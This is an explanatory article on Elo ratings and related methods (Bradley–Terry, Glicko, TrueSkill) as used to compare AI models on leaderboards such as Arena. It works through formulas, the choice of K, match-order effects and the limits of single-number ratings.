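# Elo Ratings for AI Systems: What They Predict, How They Cope with Few Matches, and How They Fail

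## What is an Elo rating and what does it predict?

An Elo rating is a number that describes how strong a player is compared with others in the same group. The gap between two players' ratings predicts the result of a match between them. The wider the gap, the more often the higher-rated player should win. Arpad Elo, a physics professor in Wisconsin, developed the method for the United States Chess Federation around 1960, and chess organisations still use it. Since 2023 it has also become a common way to compare AI systems. In these comparisons, the players are language models, coding systems or game-playing programs, and a match is one comparison with a result, such as a game or a person's vote between two models' answers.

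The method suits activities in which nobody can measure performance directly. Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, pointed out that a chess game has only three possible scores (1, ½ and 0) and that a player's tournament total depends on who else took part. Chatbots are similarly difficult to measure, because it is hard to write a program that marks answers to open-ended questions, but it is easier to say which of two answers is better.

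### The expected score

The expected score is the share of the points that a player should take from a match, where a win counts 1, a tie ½ and a loss 0. For player A with rating R_A against player B with rating R_B, the usual formula is:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Suppose A has 1600 points and B has 1500. The difference R_B − R_A is −100, and dividing by 400 gives −0.25. Ten to the power −0.25 is 0.562, so A's expected score is 1/1.562, or 64.0%, and B's is 36.0%. These are the chances of winning if ties cannot happen. When ties are possible, the expected score doesn't determine how often they occur, because a player who wins three of four matches and loses the other has the same score, 75%, as one who wins half and ties half.

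| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player | Odds, if there are no ties |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% | 1.06 to 1 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 1.33 to 1 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 1.78 to 1 |
| 200 | 76.0% | 3.16 to 1 |
| 400 | 90.9% | 10 to 1 |

The constant 400 sets the scale, so every additional 400 points of advantage multiplies the odds by ten. A different constant would stretch or shrink all the rating gaps without changing any prediction. The expected score rises more slowly as the advantage grows. The first 100 points add 14 percentage points, while the step from 300 to 400 adds only 6.

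The formula also gives the rating gap from results, as 400 × log10(E/(1 − E)), where E is the share of points a player scores. A player who scores 60% against an opponent is about 70 rating points stronger, and one who scores 75% is about 191 points stronger. A perfect score gives no finite gap, a limitation Elo noted in his own version of the calculation.

As Elo wrote, "It is only differences on the scale that have real significance." Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would not change any predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary. Elo kept 2000 as the level of a strong club player because chess players already used it, and he placed the other categories around it with enough room that nobody's rating would go negative.

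A rating therefore has meaning only within its pool, the set of players whose matches fix the scale. A lecturer at the University at Buffalo illustrates this with the statistician Nate Silver's ratings of American football teams. Silver started all 32 professional teams at 1500 points and updated their ratings from past results, ending with a range from roughly 1300 to a little over 1700. The Buffalo Bills, at 1704, would be slight underdogs against the Kansas City Chiefs, at 1722, with a 47.4% chance according to the formula. But a chess player with 1800 points does not outrank the Bills, because no chain of matches connects the two pools.

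### How a match moves the ratings

After a match, each player's rating changes in proportion to the surprise:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

The K-factor, K, is a constant that sets how far one match can move a rating. If K = 32 and B, the weaker of the two players above, wins, both ratings change by about 20.5 points. A's expected score was 0.640 and its actual score was 0, so its rating changes by 32 × (0 − 0.640) and falls to 1579.5. B's expected score was 0.360 and its actual score was 1, so its rating rises to 1520.5. If A had won as predicted, A would have gained only 11.5 points and B would have lost the same number. A tie would have lowered A's rating by 4.5 points.

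If A wins 64% of the matches, as predicted, its frequent small gains and rarer large losses cancel on average, and its rating stays roughly where it is. If A wins less often, the losses outweigh the gains and the rating drifts down until the prediction matches A's results. Elo called the system self-correcting in this sense.

With K = 32, the upset narrows the gap from 100 points to 59 and lowers A's expected score in a rematch from 64.0% to 58.4%, a large change for a single result. With K = 10, A would have lost 6.4 points and the rematch prediction would have been 62.3%. Both K-factors come from chess practice in 1978. The World Chess Federation (FIDE) used 10 because its events were long and its players' strength was fairly stable. The United States federation used 32 because most of its events were short weekend tournaments and its members varied far more. A higher K-factor gives recent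 results more weight relative to the earlier record. Elo applied the rule once per event, comparing a player's total score with the sum of the expected scores against each opponent. Computer systems commonly apply it after every match.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model of paired comparisons in 1952, before Elo began his work. Each player has a fixed positive strength p, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of the combined strength:

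P(A beats B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

A player of strength 3 therefore beats a player of strength 1 three times in four. Writing each strength as p = 10^(R/400), where R is the player's Elo rating, and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by p_A gives the expected-score formula above. Statisticians usually express the same model in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing. In that form, each player has a number, and the log-odds of A beating B equal A's number minus B's. An Elo rating is such a number multiplied by a constant.

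Elo's method and the Bradley–Terry model use the same formula for predictions but calculate ratings differently. Elo's method updates ratings as results come in. The Bradley–Terry model treats strengths as fixed unknowns, which a statistician can estimate from all the matches at once. People often call both kinds of ratings "Elo ratings". On the 400-point scale, a 100-point gap in either kind means an expected score of 64% for the higher-rated player.

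Elo originally assumed that a player's performances vary around an average according to the normal distribution, or bell curve, and he set one standard deviation equal to 200 points. The difference between two players' performances then has a standard deviation of about 283 points. For most rating gaps, his model and the formula now in common use give similar predictions. At 200 points, both give the stronger player 76.0%. At 400 points, Elo's model gives 92.1% and the current formula gives 90.9%. At 600 points, the figures are 98.3% and 96.9%, so the weaker player's chances are nearly twice as high under the current formula.

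### Scoring the predictions

One match can't show whether a prediction of 76% was right, so judging it takes many matches and a way of adding up the errors. Two measures are common.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If the ratings give the favourite 76% in each of 100 matches, the favourites should win about 76 of them. Log loss is an average penalty, and lower is better. For each match it takes the probability that the forecast gave to the result that actually happened, and the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. A favourite at 76% who wins costs the forecast 0.274, and one who loses costs it 1.427. Always predicting 50% scores 0.693 when there are no ties. Over 100 matches with the favourite at 76% each time:

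- If the favourites win 76, the forecast has perfect calibration and a log loss of 0.551.
- If the favourites win 60, the forecast is 16 percentage points too confident and its log loss is 0.736, worse than predicting 50% throughout.

Good calibration alone is weak evidence that forecasts are useful. Someone who lists the two players in random order and always gives the first a 50% chance of winning will have excellent calibration but provide no information. This shows up in their log loss, which never falls below 0.693. But log loss also depends on how closely matched the players are. Even the best possible forecast scores 0.693 when two players are equally strong, so a score close to that may reflect a pool of similar players as much as poor ratings. Comparing two rating methods by log loss therefore makes sense only on the same matches.

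*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) takes this approach. It compares Elo with several more elaborate systems by their average loss in predicting the next game, using records from chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble and StarCraft, among others. Each system forecasts a game before receiving its result, so none can lower its loss by fitting that result.

### From chess to language models

Chess had rating systems before Elo's, including Kenneth Harkness's in the United States and the British Chess Federation's. They combined a player's percentage score with the strength of the opposition, and players accepted them because the resulting lists looked about right. Elo objected that a formula without a derivation probably contains hidden assumptions. In 1959 he became chairman of a United States Chess Federation committee on ratings and set out to build a system from probability theory. The federation adopted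 it in 1960, Elo first described it in print in 1961, and FIDE adopted it in 1970. Berg notes in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* that FIDE has kept it since, although more sophisticated systems have appeared. Elo never regarded the system as specific to chess, and in his 1978 book he described it as applicable to any competition between pairs of individuals or teams.

Elo ratings came to language models through the site now called Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, which began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. On 3 May 2023, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues published a first list of nine models in *Chatbot Arena* (2023), rated from about 4,700 votes collected in a week. Vicuna-13B came first with 1169 points and StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B last with 858, a gap that predicts a score of 86% for Vicuna. They mention an earlier paper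 by the AI company Anthropic that had already rated language models this way.

The voting procedure has stayed much the same. According to Arena's *How It Works*, a visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one, and the site then reveals the models' names. Voters have also been able to declare a tie. Arena's *FAQ* says that only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking, and that the site draws new models after each vote. It also says that the ratings now come from the Bradley–Terry model, whereas the 2023 list used Elo's method.

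Since March 2026, Arena has also collected votes by turning 10% of its ordinary one-model conversations into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that these votes have counted since 12 May. The prompts tend to be longer and harder than those in Arena's other comparisons, and the site discards the comparison if the user skips the vote, so these votes include no ties.

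On 22 November 2026, the text list of Arena (2026) covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points, 7 more than Gemini 4 Argon, which gives it an expected score of 51.0% against Argon. Its expected score is 54.9% against the model in fifteenth place, which had 1493 points. Voters can therefore find it hard to distinguish models that are many ranks apart. The leader's expected score rises to 78% against Granite 4.1 8B, a much smaller model with 1305 points.

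Arena (2026) has a separate list for web-development work, including tasks in which the model uses tools over many steps. By 19 June, it had gathered 391,241 votes on 90 models. According to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the list in the week to 6 September with 1797 ± 24 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 1762 ± 16. The 35-point gap predicts that Astra would win 55% of head-to-head votes between the two.

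AI agents that play games are closer to the chess players Elo ratings were designed for. HoldemAgentBench tests AI agents at poker. Its *Scoring Methodology* (2026) starts every agent at 1500 points and uses K = 32. Poker has no natural equivalent of a draw in chess, so the test declares a draw when the confidence intervals of the players' results overlap.

Some AI rankings resemble Elo rankings but work differently. Arena bases its ranking of general-purpose agents, launched in June 2026, on records of single sessions instead of pairwise votes, using signals such as task success and recovery from tool errors. The expected-score formula therefore does not apply to its numbers.

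### Predicting a match and ordering the players

Elo wanted a rating system to rank players, but he thought a proper one should also go "a step beyond mere ranking" and estimate how much stronger one player is than another. Zheng and colleagues had both aims as well. They wanted a unique order, so that for any two models one could tell which ranks higher or whether they tie. They also compared the win rates predicted by the ratings with the observed ones and found that the predictions did relatively well. Since the ratings were calculated from the same votes, that comparison shows how well the formula fits those votes, but is weaker evidence of how well it would predict new ones.

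A set of ratings can rank models correctly but predict win rates badly, or predict well but get the order wrong. Doubling every gap in a correct set of ratings keeps the order, but it turns a true 64% win rate into a prediction of 76%, which raises the log loss. By contrast, taking 8 points from the leader of Arena's text list would put the second model first but change no predicted win rate by more than about 1.2 percentage points. For software and IT prompts, Arena (2026) showed a lead of a single point, 1549 to 1548. That predicts about 501 wins for the leader in 1,000 matches without ties, so the forecast would be almost equally good if the two models were swapped. A low log loss is therefore poor evidence that the first-placed model should be first.

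## Should ratings be updated match by match or fitted to all matches at once?

Updating ratings match by match (an online update) and fitting them to all matches at once (a batch fit) often give similar ratings when the players' strengths are constant and the record is long. An online update changes two ratings after each match and never returns to that match, so recent results count for more than old ones. A batch fit finds the ratings that best explain the whole record, giving old and recent matches equal weight. The batch fit is the better choice for language models that don't change, when every vote has been saved. Online updating suits players whose strength changes, including some AI systems.

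### Three matches in three orders

Suppose A and B both start at 1500 points, K is 32, and A wins two of their three matches. The table shows A's rating after each match, depending on which match B wins. B's rating is always 3000 minus A's.

| Winners, in order | After match 1 | After match 2 | After match 3 | A's final lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B | 1516.0 | 1530.5 | 1511.7 | 23.5 |
| A, B, A | 1516.0 | 1498.5 | 1514.7 | 29.3 |
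| B, A, A | 1484.0 | 1501.5 | 1517.3 | 34.7 |

In the top row, A is 61 points ahead when it loses, so the loss is unexpected and lowers its rating by 18.8 points. In the bottom row, A loses 16 points because the ratings are level at the time. It then gains more from its wins than in the top row, because it is behind or nearly level before each one. A's expected score in a fourth match is 53.4% after the top row's sequence and 55.0% after the bottom row's.

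Reordering the matches can also change who is ahead. If A and B had each won once, the winner of the second match would lead by 2.9 points.

Updating ratings match by match makes recent results count more. This is reasonable for a chess player, because the latest game is better evidence of current form than an older one. But a language model with fixed weights doesn't change between matches, so the order of the votes contains no information about its strength.

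### What K trades away

A larger K corrects a wrong rating sooner but makes a correct one fluctuate more. This trade-off is easiest to calculate for two equally strong players who meet only each other and never tie, so the approximate figures below are for that case. The middle column shows how many matches it takes to halve an error in the gap between their ratings. The right-hand column shows the standard deviation of the gap once it has settled around its true value of zero.

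| K | Matches to halve an error | Standard deviation of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 13 points |
| 8 | 30 | 38 points |
| 16 | 15 | 54 points |
| 32 | 7 | 78 points |

Quadrupling K corrects the ratings four times as fast but roughly doubles the noise. At K = 32, the ratings of two equal players will often be 78 points apart, which implies an expected score of 61% for one of them. Playing more matches doesn't remove this noise if K is constant, because the millionth match changes the ratings by the same rule as the tenth.

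One remedy is to lower K as a player's record grows. Wei-Lin Chiang and colleagues at Arena noted in *New Models & Elo System Update* (2023) that the United States Chess Federation sets K according to how many games and tournaments a player has completed. Newcomers' ratings can then change quickly while established players' ratings stay steady, but the number of games is only a rough guide to how well we know a player's strength. If someone with 500 games returned after ten years away, their rating would still change slowly.

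### Glicko and TrueSkill

Mark Glickman, a statistician at Boston University, designed a rating system in the mid-1990s that stores the uncertainty directly. Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, described the fundamental weakness of Elo's method as treating all ratings as equally precise. In the Glicko system, each player has a rating r and a ratings deviation, RD, which measures how uncertain the rating is. For a single match, the update formulas from Glickman, in *GLICKO-BOOST*, reduce to these steps, if neither player has an advantage from moving first:

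1. Calculate a discount for the opponent's uncertainty: g = 1/√(1 + 3q²RD_opp²/π²), where q = ln(10)/400 ≈ 0.00576.
2. Calculate the expected score with the rating gap shrunk by that discount: E = 1/(1 + 10^(−g(r − r_opp)/400)).
3. Calculate how much the match reveals: 1/d² = q²g²E(1 − E).
4. Reduce the uncertainty: new RD = 1/√(1/RD² + 1/d²).
5. Move the rating: new r = r + (new RD)² × q × g × (score − E).

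In the earlier upset, B, rated 1500, beat A, rated 1600, and Elo's rule with K = 32 moved both ratings by 20.5 points. Now suppose B is a newcomer with an RD of 200 and A is an established player with an RD of 50.

For B, the discount g is 0.988, because A's rating is fairly certain, and the expected score is 0.362. B's RD falls from 200 to 175.5, and its rating rises by 112 points to 1612. For A, g is only 0.844, because B's rating is still uncertain, and the expected score is 0.619. A's RD barely changes, from 50 to 49.7, and its rating falls by 7 points to 1593. The multiplier on the difference between actual and expected score, which corresponds to K in Elo, is about 175 for B and 12 for A.

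A player's RD falls as they play matches and rises as time passes. In the original Glicko system, the RD at the end of each period becomes √(RD² + c²), where c is a constant, up to a ceiling of 350. The player who returns after ten years therefore starts with a large RD, and their rating changes quickly again. Glicko also processes all of a period's matches together, using the ratings players had when the period began. The order of matches within a period therefore doesn't affect the ratings, but the order of the periods does.

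TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed for its Xbox Live gaming service, follows the same idea. The system, described by Herbrich, Minka and Graepel in *TrueSkill*, represents each player's skill by a bell curve with a mean and a variance. After a match, it calculates a new curve for each player and uses it as the starting point for the next match, with a little variance added in case the player's skill has changed. The wider the curve, the further a match moves it. On Xbox Live, newcomers started with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 8.33, and the leaderboard listed the mean minus three standard deviations, so a newcomer started at zero and could not reach the top with a few lucky wins. Unlike Elo's method, TrueSkill can also infer individual skills from team results.

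Herbrich and colleagues compared TrueSkill with Elo at K = 24 on thousands of matches from a test version of the game Halo 2. In one-against-one matches, Elo predicted the wrong winner 33.2% of the time and TrueSkill 32.4%. In games between small teams, Elo was slightly better, at 34.9% against 35.2%. TrueSkill's advantage was clearer early in a player's record. For two of the highest-rated players in eight-player games, its ratings settled after about ten games, while Elo's approached the same level slowly. Storing an uncertainty for each rating, as TrueSkill does, mostly helps with newcomers and made little difference to the average prediction in this comparison.

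### Fitting the whole record

A batch fit asks which ratings would have made the observed results most probable. Let y_ij be the number of times player i beat player j, and let p_ij be the probability of that result according to the expected-score formula. If there are no ties, the likelihood of the whole record is a product over all pairs:

L = ∏ (p_ij)^(y_ij) × (p_ji)^(y_ji)

Fitting means finding the ratings that make L as large as possible. L is a product with one factor for each match, so the order of play doesn't affect it. The result depends only on who beat whom and how often. Chiang and colleagues count each tie as half a win and half a loss.

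In the three-match example, the likelihood is p²(1 − p), where p is A's chance of beating B. It equals 0.125 at p = 0.5 and reaches its maximum of 0.148 at p = 2/3. The fitted gap is therefore 120 points in all three orders, compared with 23 to 35 points from the online update. The larger figure is no more trustworthy, since three matches provide little evidence about a player's strength. The online gap is smaller because the ratings started equal and each update could move them only a limited amount, while the batch fit set A's chance of winning to its observed rate of two in three.

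With many players, the fit has no such simple solution, so a computer adjusts the ratings until no further change raises the likelihood. Each player's predicted total score then equals their actual total. The online update moves the ratings in the same direction by taking one small step of gradient descent on the log loss after each match, but it doesn't ensure that the totals match.

The batch fit fails if a player has won every match, because the likelihood keeps rising as that player's rating goes to infinity. Arena published an extended version of the model with an optional penalty on large ratings, which prevents this and ensures a single solution. The batch fit also needs the complete record in one place, and a new result can change the rating of anyone connected to the two players involved. An online update needs only the two players' current ratings, which suited a chess federation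 calculating ratings in 1960.

*Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) explains that ratings fitted to all matches at once approach the true strengths as matches accumulate, if those strengths are fixed. Ratings updated match by match keep fluctuating however many matches are played, which is a drawback when strengths are constant but an advantage when they change.

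### How much order matters for language models

Boubdir, Kim and colleagues measured the effect of match order by simulation in *Elo Uncovered* (NeurIPS 2024). They generated 1,000 results between two models, with a chosen win rate and no ties, and started both models at 1400 points. They shuffled these results up to 10,000 times and recalculated the ratings from the start after each shuffle. They also varied K from 1 to 64.

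When the better model won at least 60% of the time, the ratings were stable. With win rates close to 50%, the two ratings from a single match order kept crossing, and the weaker model could finish ahead. This happened because a 55% win rate corresponds to a gap of 35 points, and at K = 16 the gap typically fluctuates by more than that. A larger K made the instability worse. Averaging over 100 match orders removed most of it, and a model with a 55% win rate then consistently came out ahead.

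They also simulated three models, with A playing B and B playing C, but A never playing C. In one scenario, A beat B 75% of the time and B beat C 75% of the time, so the true rating gap in each pair was 191 points. With K = 16, processing the matches in a single order put A 270 points ahead of B, while averaging over 100 orders put A 178 points ahead.

Averaging cannot repair a K that is too small. In another scenario, A beat B 75% of the time and B beat C only 51% of the time, so B should have been about 7 points above C. The results for B and C were:

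| Setting | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| K = 1, one order | 1337 | 1360 |
| K = 1, average of 100 orders | 1343 | 1361 |
| K = 16, one order | 1379 | 1312 |
| K = 16, average of 100 orders | 1341 | 1333 |

With K = 1, C stayed above B even after averaging, because B was losing points to A and C's rating didn't fall as fast as B's. Averaging didn't remove this error because slow adjustment affects every match order alike. At K = 16, the average ranked the models correctly, with almost exactly the right gap. A 51% win rate is a hard test for any method, though, because a model with that true rate fails to win a majority of 1,000 matches about one time in four.

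Boubdir and colleagues then repeated the exercise with Arena votes. They removed ties, kept pairs of models with at least 300 remaining votes, and sampled 300 votes from each pair. Anthropic's Claude-1 beat Claude-2.1 in 59% of these votes, and its rating was higher for every K and number of shuffles they tried. Votes between the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 split 51 to 49. Their ratings were volatile when computed from a single order but steadied with 100 or more shuffles. They recommend averaging over at least 100 orders and using a smaller K for closely matched models and a larger K when one model is clearly better. The advice on K is hard to follow in practice because it requires knowing how close the models are, which is part of what the ratings are meant to show.

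### Why Arena changed methods

Arena had run into the same problem when it launched in May 2023. Its online ratings varied considerably, so Chiang and colleagues looked for a K that would keep the list stable and still let new models climb quickly, but eventually decided to shuffle the votes 1,000 times and combine the resulting ratings. In December 2023, with more than 130,000 votes on over 40 models, they replaced online Elo with a batch fit of the Bradley–Terry model.

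They said that rating language models differs from rating chess players in two ways. Arena had the full history of votes, so it didn't need a method that works without that history. Most models were also static, so there were no changes in skill to track.

The switch also corrected the confidence intervals, which are meant to show how uncertain each rating is. Arena had taken them from the spread of the ratings from 1,000 shuffled orders of the votes. These intervals were too wide because that spread measures how much a rating from a single order varies, and an average over 1,000 orders varies much less. With the batch fit, Chiang and colleagues used the bootstrap. They drew random samples from the recorded votes, fitted the model to each sample and measured how much the ratings varied. Newly added models with few votes now had visibly wider intervals than established ones.

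Chiang and colleagues found that the two methods gave very similar average ratings and almost identical rankings. Averaging over 1,000 shuffles of the match order had already removed most of the order dependence, so Arena's gains from switching were a simpler calculation and a better estimate of the ratings' uncertainty.

LMArena's *Arena-Rank* describes the open-source package that Arena now uses to calculate its ratings. The package takes a table of comparisons, fits the Bradley–Terry model and returns each model's rating with a confidence interval. According to LMArena, it runs more than 30 times as fast as the earlier code, calculates the intervals from a formula instead of refitting Bradley–Terry to many samples, and reweights the votes to treat models with fewer matches fairly. Arena's policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, says that anyone can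 audit the leaderboard with the package and the part of the voting data that Arena releases.

A batch fit also makes it easy to account for influences other than the two models' strengths. Arena-Rank can estimate the effect of answer characteristics, such as style, along with the ratings. Arena used this feature in May 2026, when it began counting votes from converted one-model conversations. Those votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term to the fit for each bias so that they would not distort the ratings.

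Since December 2025, Arena has also published a rank spread beside each model's position, showing the best and worst ranks the model could hold. The best rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above that model's interval. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of that model's interval. Models whose spreads overlap count as tied, even though the list gives each a separate position.

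### A study that recommends Glicko

*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) makes a different recommendation for data like Arena's. It uses two datasets to compare Elo, Glicko, the Bradley–Terry model and a method based on random walks between models. The Arena dataset has 244,978 matches among 57 models, spread very unevenly, with 954 for some models and more than 30,000 for others. The SLAM dataset has 2,858 matches among 11 models, with between 501 and 529 for each.

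They calculated ratings from 75% of each dataset and used them to predict how many times each model would beat each opponent in the remaining 25%. They also counted how often the ranking kept three models in order when the first usually beat the second and the second usually beat the third.

| Method | Arena: prediction (F1) | Arena: order kept | SLAM: prediction (F1) | SLAM: order kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
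| Elo | 0.90 | 68.2% | 0.87 | 52.5% |
| Glicko | 0.88 | 56.5% | 0.88 | 53.3% |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.82 | 77.3% | 0.87 | 56.7% |
| Random walks | 0.77 | 51.4% | 0.88 | 51.7% |

On the evenly matched SLAM data, the methods predicted almost equally well. On the Arena data, Elo predicted best and the Bradley–Terry model kept the order best. Daynauth and colleagues nevertheless advise against Elo because its results depended heavily on K. They recommend Glicko for large, uneven datasets, arguing that its ratings deviation stops a model with few matches from rising too high. They recommend Bradley–Terry for small datasets and for large ones with evenly distributed matches.

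Arena uses Bradley–Terry, but its data are large and uneven, so this advice implies that it should use Glicko. The prediction scores are a weak reason to switch, because they use F1, which treats the two sides of a match differently. F1 combines the share of predicted wins that occurred with the share of actual wins that were predicted. If a model is forecast to win 15 of 100 matches and wins 5, it scores 0.50. Its opponent, forecast to win 85, wins 95 and scores 0.94 for the same error. Log loss would give both the same penalty.

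The explanation for Bradley–Terry's low score is also doubtful. Daynauth and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of estimating rare events, citing GPT-4 Turbo's 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. But these losses are about a quarter of its matches, so they are not rare. A plain batch fit must also reproduce each model's total score on the data it is fitted to, so it should not consistently overestimate GPT-4 Turbo on a random sample of similar matches. If the held-out matches were the latest ones, Elo may have benefited from giving recent votes more weight, but the paper gives only the proportions of the split.

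Its evidence on stability is more useful. In an appendix, Daynauth and colleagues ran Elo twice on the SLAM data with K = 25, averaging over 10,000 random match orders each time, and the two runs ranked a pair of models differently. They conclude that shuffling is not enough, contrary to the advice in *Elo Uncovered*. But the two models were probably nearly tied. In the three-model simulations at K = 16, averages over 100 orders had standard errors of about 3 points, and 10,000 orders would reduce that to about 0.3. A batch fit would conveniently return the same ranking every time, but that ranking would be based on no better evidence about which of two nearly equal models is stronger.

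### Players that change

A fit that weights every match equally works poorly for an agent that is still training. Suppose the agent wins half of its first 500 matches against a fixed opponent and, after further training, 75% of the next 500. The batch fit uses the overall win rate of 62.5% and puts the agent 89 points ahead, although its current lead is 191. An online update with K = 32 would cover most of the difference within about 50 matches, but the rating would be noisier. Glicko can also be made more responsive. Glickman's Glicko-boost version raises a player's RD after a month of results far above expectation, so that a fast improver's rating changes in larger steps.

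Another solution is to save copies of the agent at intervals and rate each as a separate player. Each copy's strength is constant, so the ratings can again be fitted to all matches at once. This requires knowing when the agent changed, which outsiders may not know even though its developers do.

Human players also change. RedTeam Arena, which rates models, target phrases and human players together, updates its ratings after each match, according to Angelopoulos and colleagues.

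Hosted language models are harder to classify. Their weights may be fixed for months, but the company that runs them can replace them overnight under the same name. On 27 June 2023, for example, OpenAI's service switched automatically from the March version of GPT-4, GPT-4-0314, to the June version, GPT-4-0613. Arena combined the votes for both until Chiang and colleagues adopted the batch fit. Because that method assumes constant strength, they separated the versions, and found that the March version rated 1201 and the June version 1152.

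They suggested that voters might really prefer the older version, that the voters or their prompts might have changed over the summer, or that the comparison was unfair because the March version had never been matched against the models added after July. To find out, they brought the March version back and collected 1,000 new votes, in which it still did well.

The two versions were closer in direct matches than their ratings imply. A 49-point gap predicts a score of 57% for the March version. In the Arena votes that Boubdir and colleagues used, it won 50.9% of 324 matches against the June version, excluding ties. A true rate of 57% is just outside the 95% margin of error for that result. Part of the gap may therefore have come from when the two versions played and which opponents they faced. A batch fit can't separate these effects from strength unless it includes terms for them.

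Splitting a model's record works only if we know when the model changed. Willison (2025) called the model name chatgpt-4o-latest risky to build software on, because OpenAI tended to change the model behind it without warning. A batch fit would average the versions together, while an online rating would move towards the new version's strength even if nobody noticed the change.

When the date of a model's change is known, a simple alternative is to discard the votes from before it. In July 2026, Arena recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four of its leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, without giving a reason. With a cutoff, a batch fit still doesn't depend on the order of the remaining votes, but it loses the information in earlier votes about behaviour that didn't change.

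## What does a single rating assume about strength?

Online updates and batch fits both reduce the record of matches to one number per player. In *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note that n players have n(n − 1)/2 pairwise win rates, but the Bradley–Terry model has only n − 1 numbers to adjust. For the 427 AI models on Arena's text list, it must predict 90,951 win rates from 426 rating gaps. These predictions can be right only if the win rates follow a particular pattern.

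### From transitive to additive

Let p_AB be A's expected score against B. Each of these conditions on three players is stricter than the one above it:

- Weak stochastic transitivity: if p_AB ≥ ½ and p_BC ≥ ½, then p_AC ≥ ½. If A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then C doesn't tend to beat A.
- Strong stochastic transitivity: if p_AB ≥ ½ and p_BC ≥ ½, then p_AC ≥ max(p_AB, p_BC). A does at least as well against C as A does against B, and at least as well as B does against C.
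- Additive log-odds: log(p_AC/(1 − p_AC)) = log(p_AB/(1 − p_AB)) + log(p_BC/(1 − p_BC)). The odds of A beating C are the other two odds multiplied together.

"Stochastic" means that the conditions apply to chances, so the weaker player can still win a given match. If A scores 75% against B, and B scores 75% against C, the conditions allow these scores for A against C:

| Condition | A's expected score against C |
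|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 50% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least 75% |
| Additive log-odds | exactly 90% |

The 90% comes from multiplying odds of 3 to 1 by odds of 3 to 1, which gives 9 to 1. In rating points, odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a gap of 191, and two such gaps add up to 382, which predicts 90%.

Weak transitivity is enough to put the players in order. Strong transitivity also means that a player higher in the order does at least as well as a lower one against every opponent. Strong transitivity fails if a chess player is better than a clubmate overall but does worse than the clubmate does against one particular opponent.

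The Bradley–Terry model needs the additive condition because of the curve it uses to turn rating gaps into expected scores. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes a wider class of models, in which the expected score can be any increasing function of the difference between two players' ratings. Elo's original bell-curve model belongs to this class. If A is expected to score 75% against B, and B 75% against C, Elo's original model gives A an expected score of 91% against C, while Bradley–Terry gives 90%.

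### Transitive results that no rating can fit

In a card game where luck alone decides half the matches and the better player wins the rest, the better player would win 75% of the time, however large the difference in skill. If A is better than B and B is better than C, A would beat C 75% of the time, the same rate at which A beats B and B beats C. These results satisfy both kinds of stochastic transitivity but are not additive.

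If all three pairs play equally often, the batch fit puts A 131 points above B and B 131 points above C:

| Match | True win rate | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 75% | 68% |
| B against C | 75% | 68% |
| A against C | 75% | 82% |

A's predicted scores average the correct 75%, as in any batch fit, but the prediction for every pair is wrong. More data only makes the fit settle more precisely on the same wrong predictions, which have an average log loss of 0.575, compared with 0.562 for the true win rates. A different curve wouldn't help either, because A is rated further above C than above B, so any curve that keeps rising must predict a higher score for A against C than against B.

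Results can also fail to be additive because strength has more than one component. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, give an example with four cars whose fuel economies are 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre. Car 1 is also the most comfortable and car 4 the least. A buyer always picks the more economical car if the difference is at least 10 kilometres per litre, and otherwise usually picks the more comfortable one. The chances in their example are:

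- Car 1 beats car 2 six times in eight, and car 3 beats car 4 five times in eight.
- Car 1 beats car 3 seven times in eight, and car 2 beats car 4 every time.

One number per car cannot explain these results. If it could, the first line would mean that the gap between cars 1 and 2 is larger than the gap between cars 3 and 4. The gap between cars 1 and 3 would then be larger than the gap between cars 2 and 4, so car 1 should do better against car 3 than car 2 does against car 4. The second line contradicts this. Shah and colleagues proved that such cases exist for any number of items from four up, and that no one-number model closely approximates some of them, whatever curve it uses to turn rating gaps into win probabilities.

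They also point to older experiments on how people choose. In one from 1997, Ballinger and Wilcox rejected all the parametric models they tested but found that strong stochastic transitivity "usually survives scrutiny".

### Do real games behave this way?

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* that many real games have a clear order of players but not additive log-odds. They point out that Elo can then get even the order wrong, for example when player A narrowly beats both B and C, while B beats C heavily.

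Suppose A wins 60% of its matches against both B and C, and B beats C 90% of the time. A should rank first because it usually beats both of the others. But if every pair plays equally often, the batch fit orders players by overall score, which is 65% for B and 60% for A. It puts B 25 points ahead of A and predicts that B will win 54% of their matches, when B wins 40%.

These results satisfy weak but not strong transitivity, since A does worse than B against C. Under strong transitivity, a player higher in the order does at least as well against every opponent, so with equal pairings it can't have a lower overall score than a player below it.

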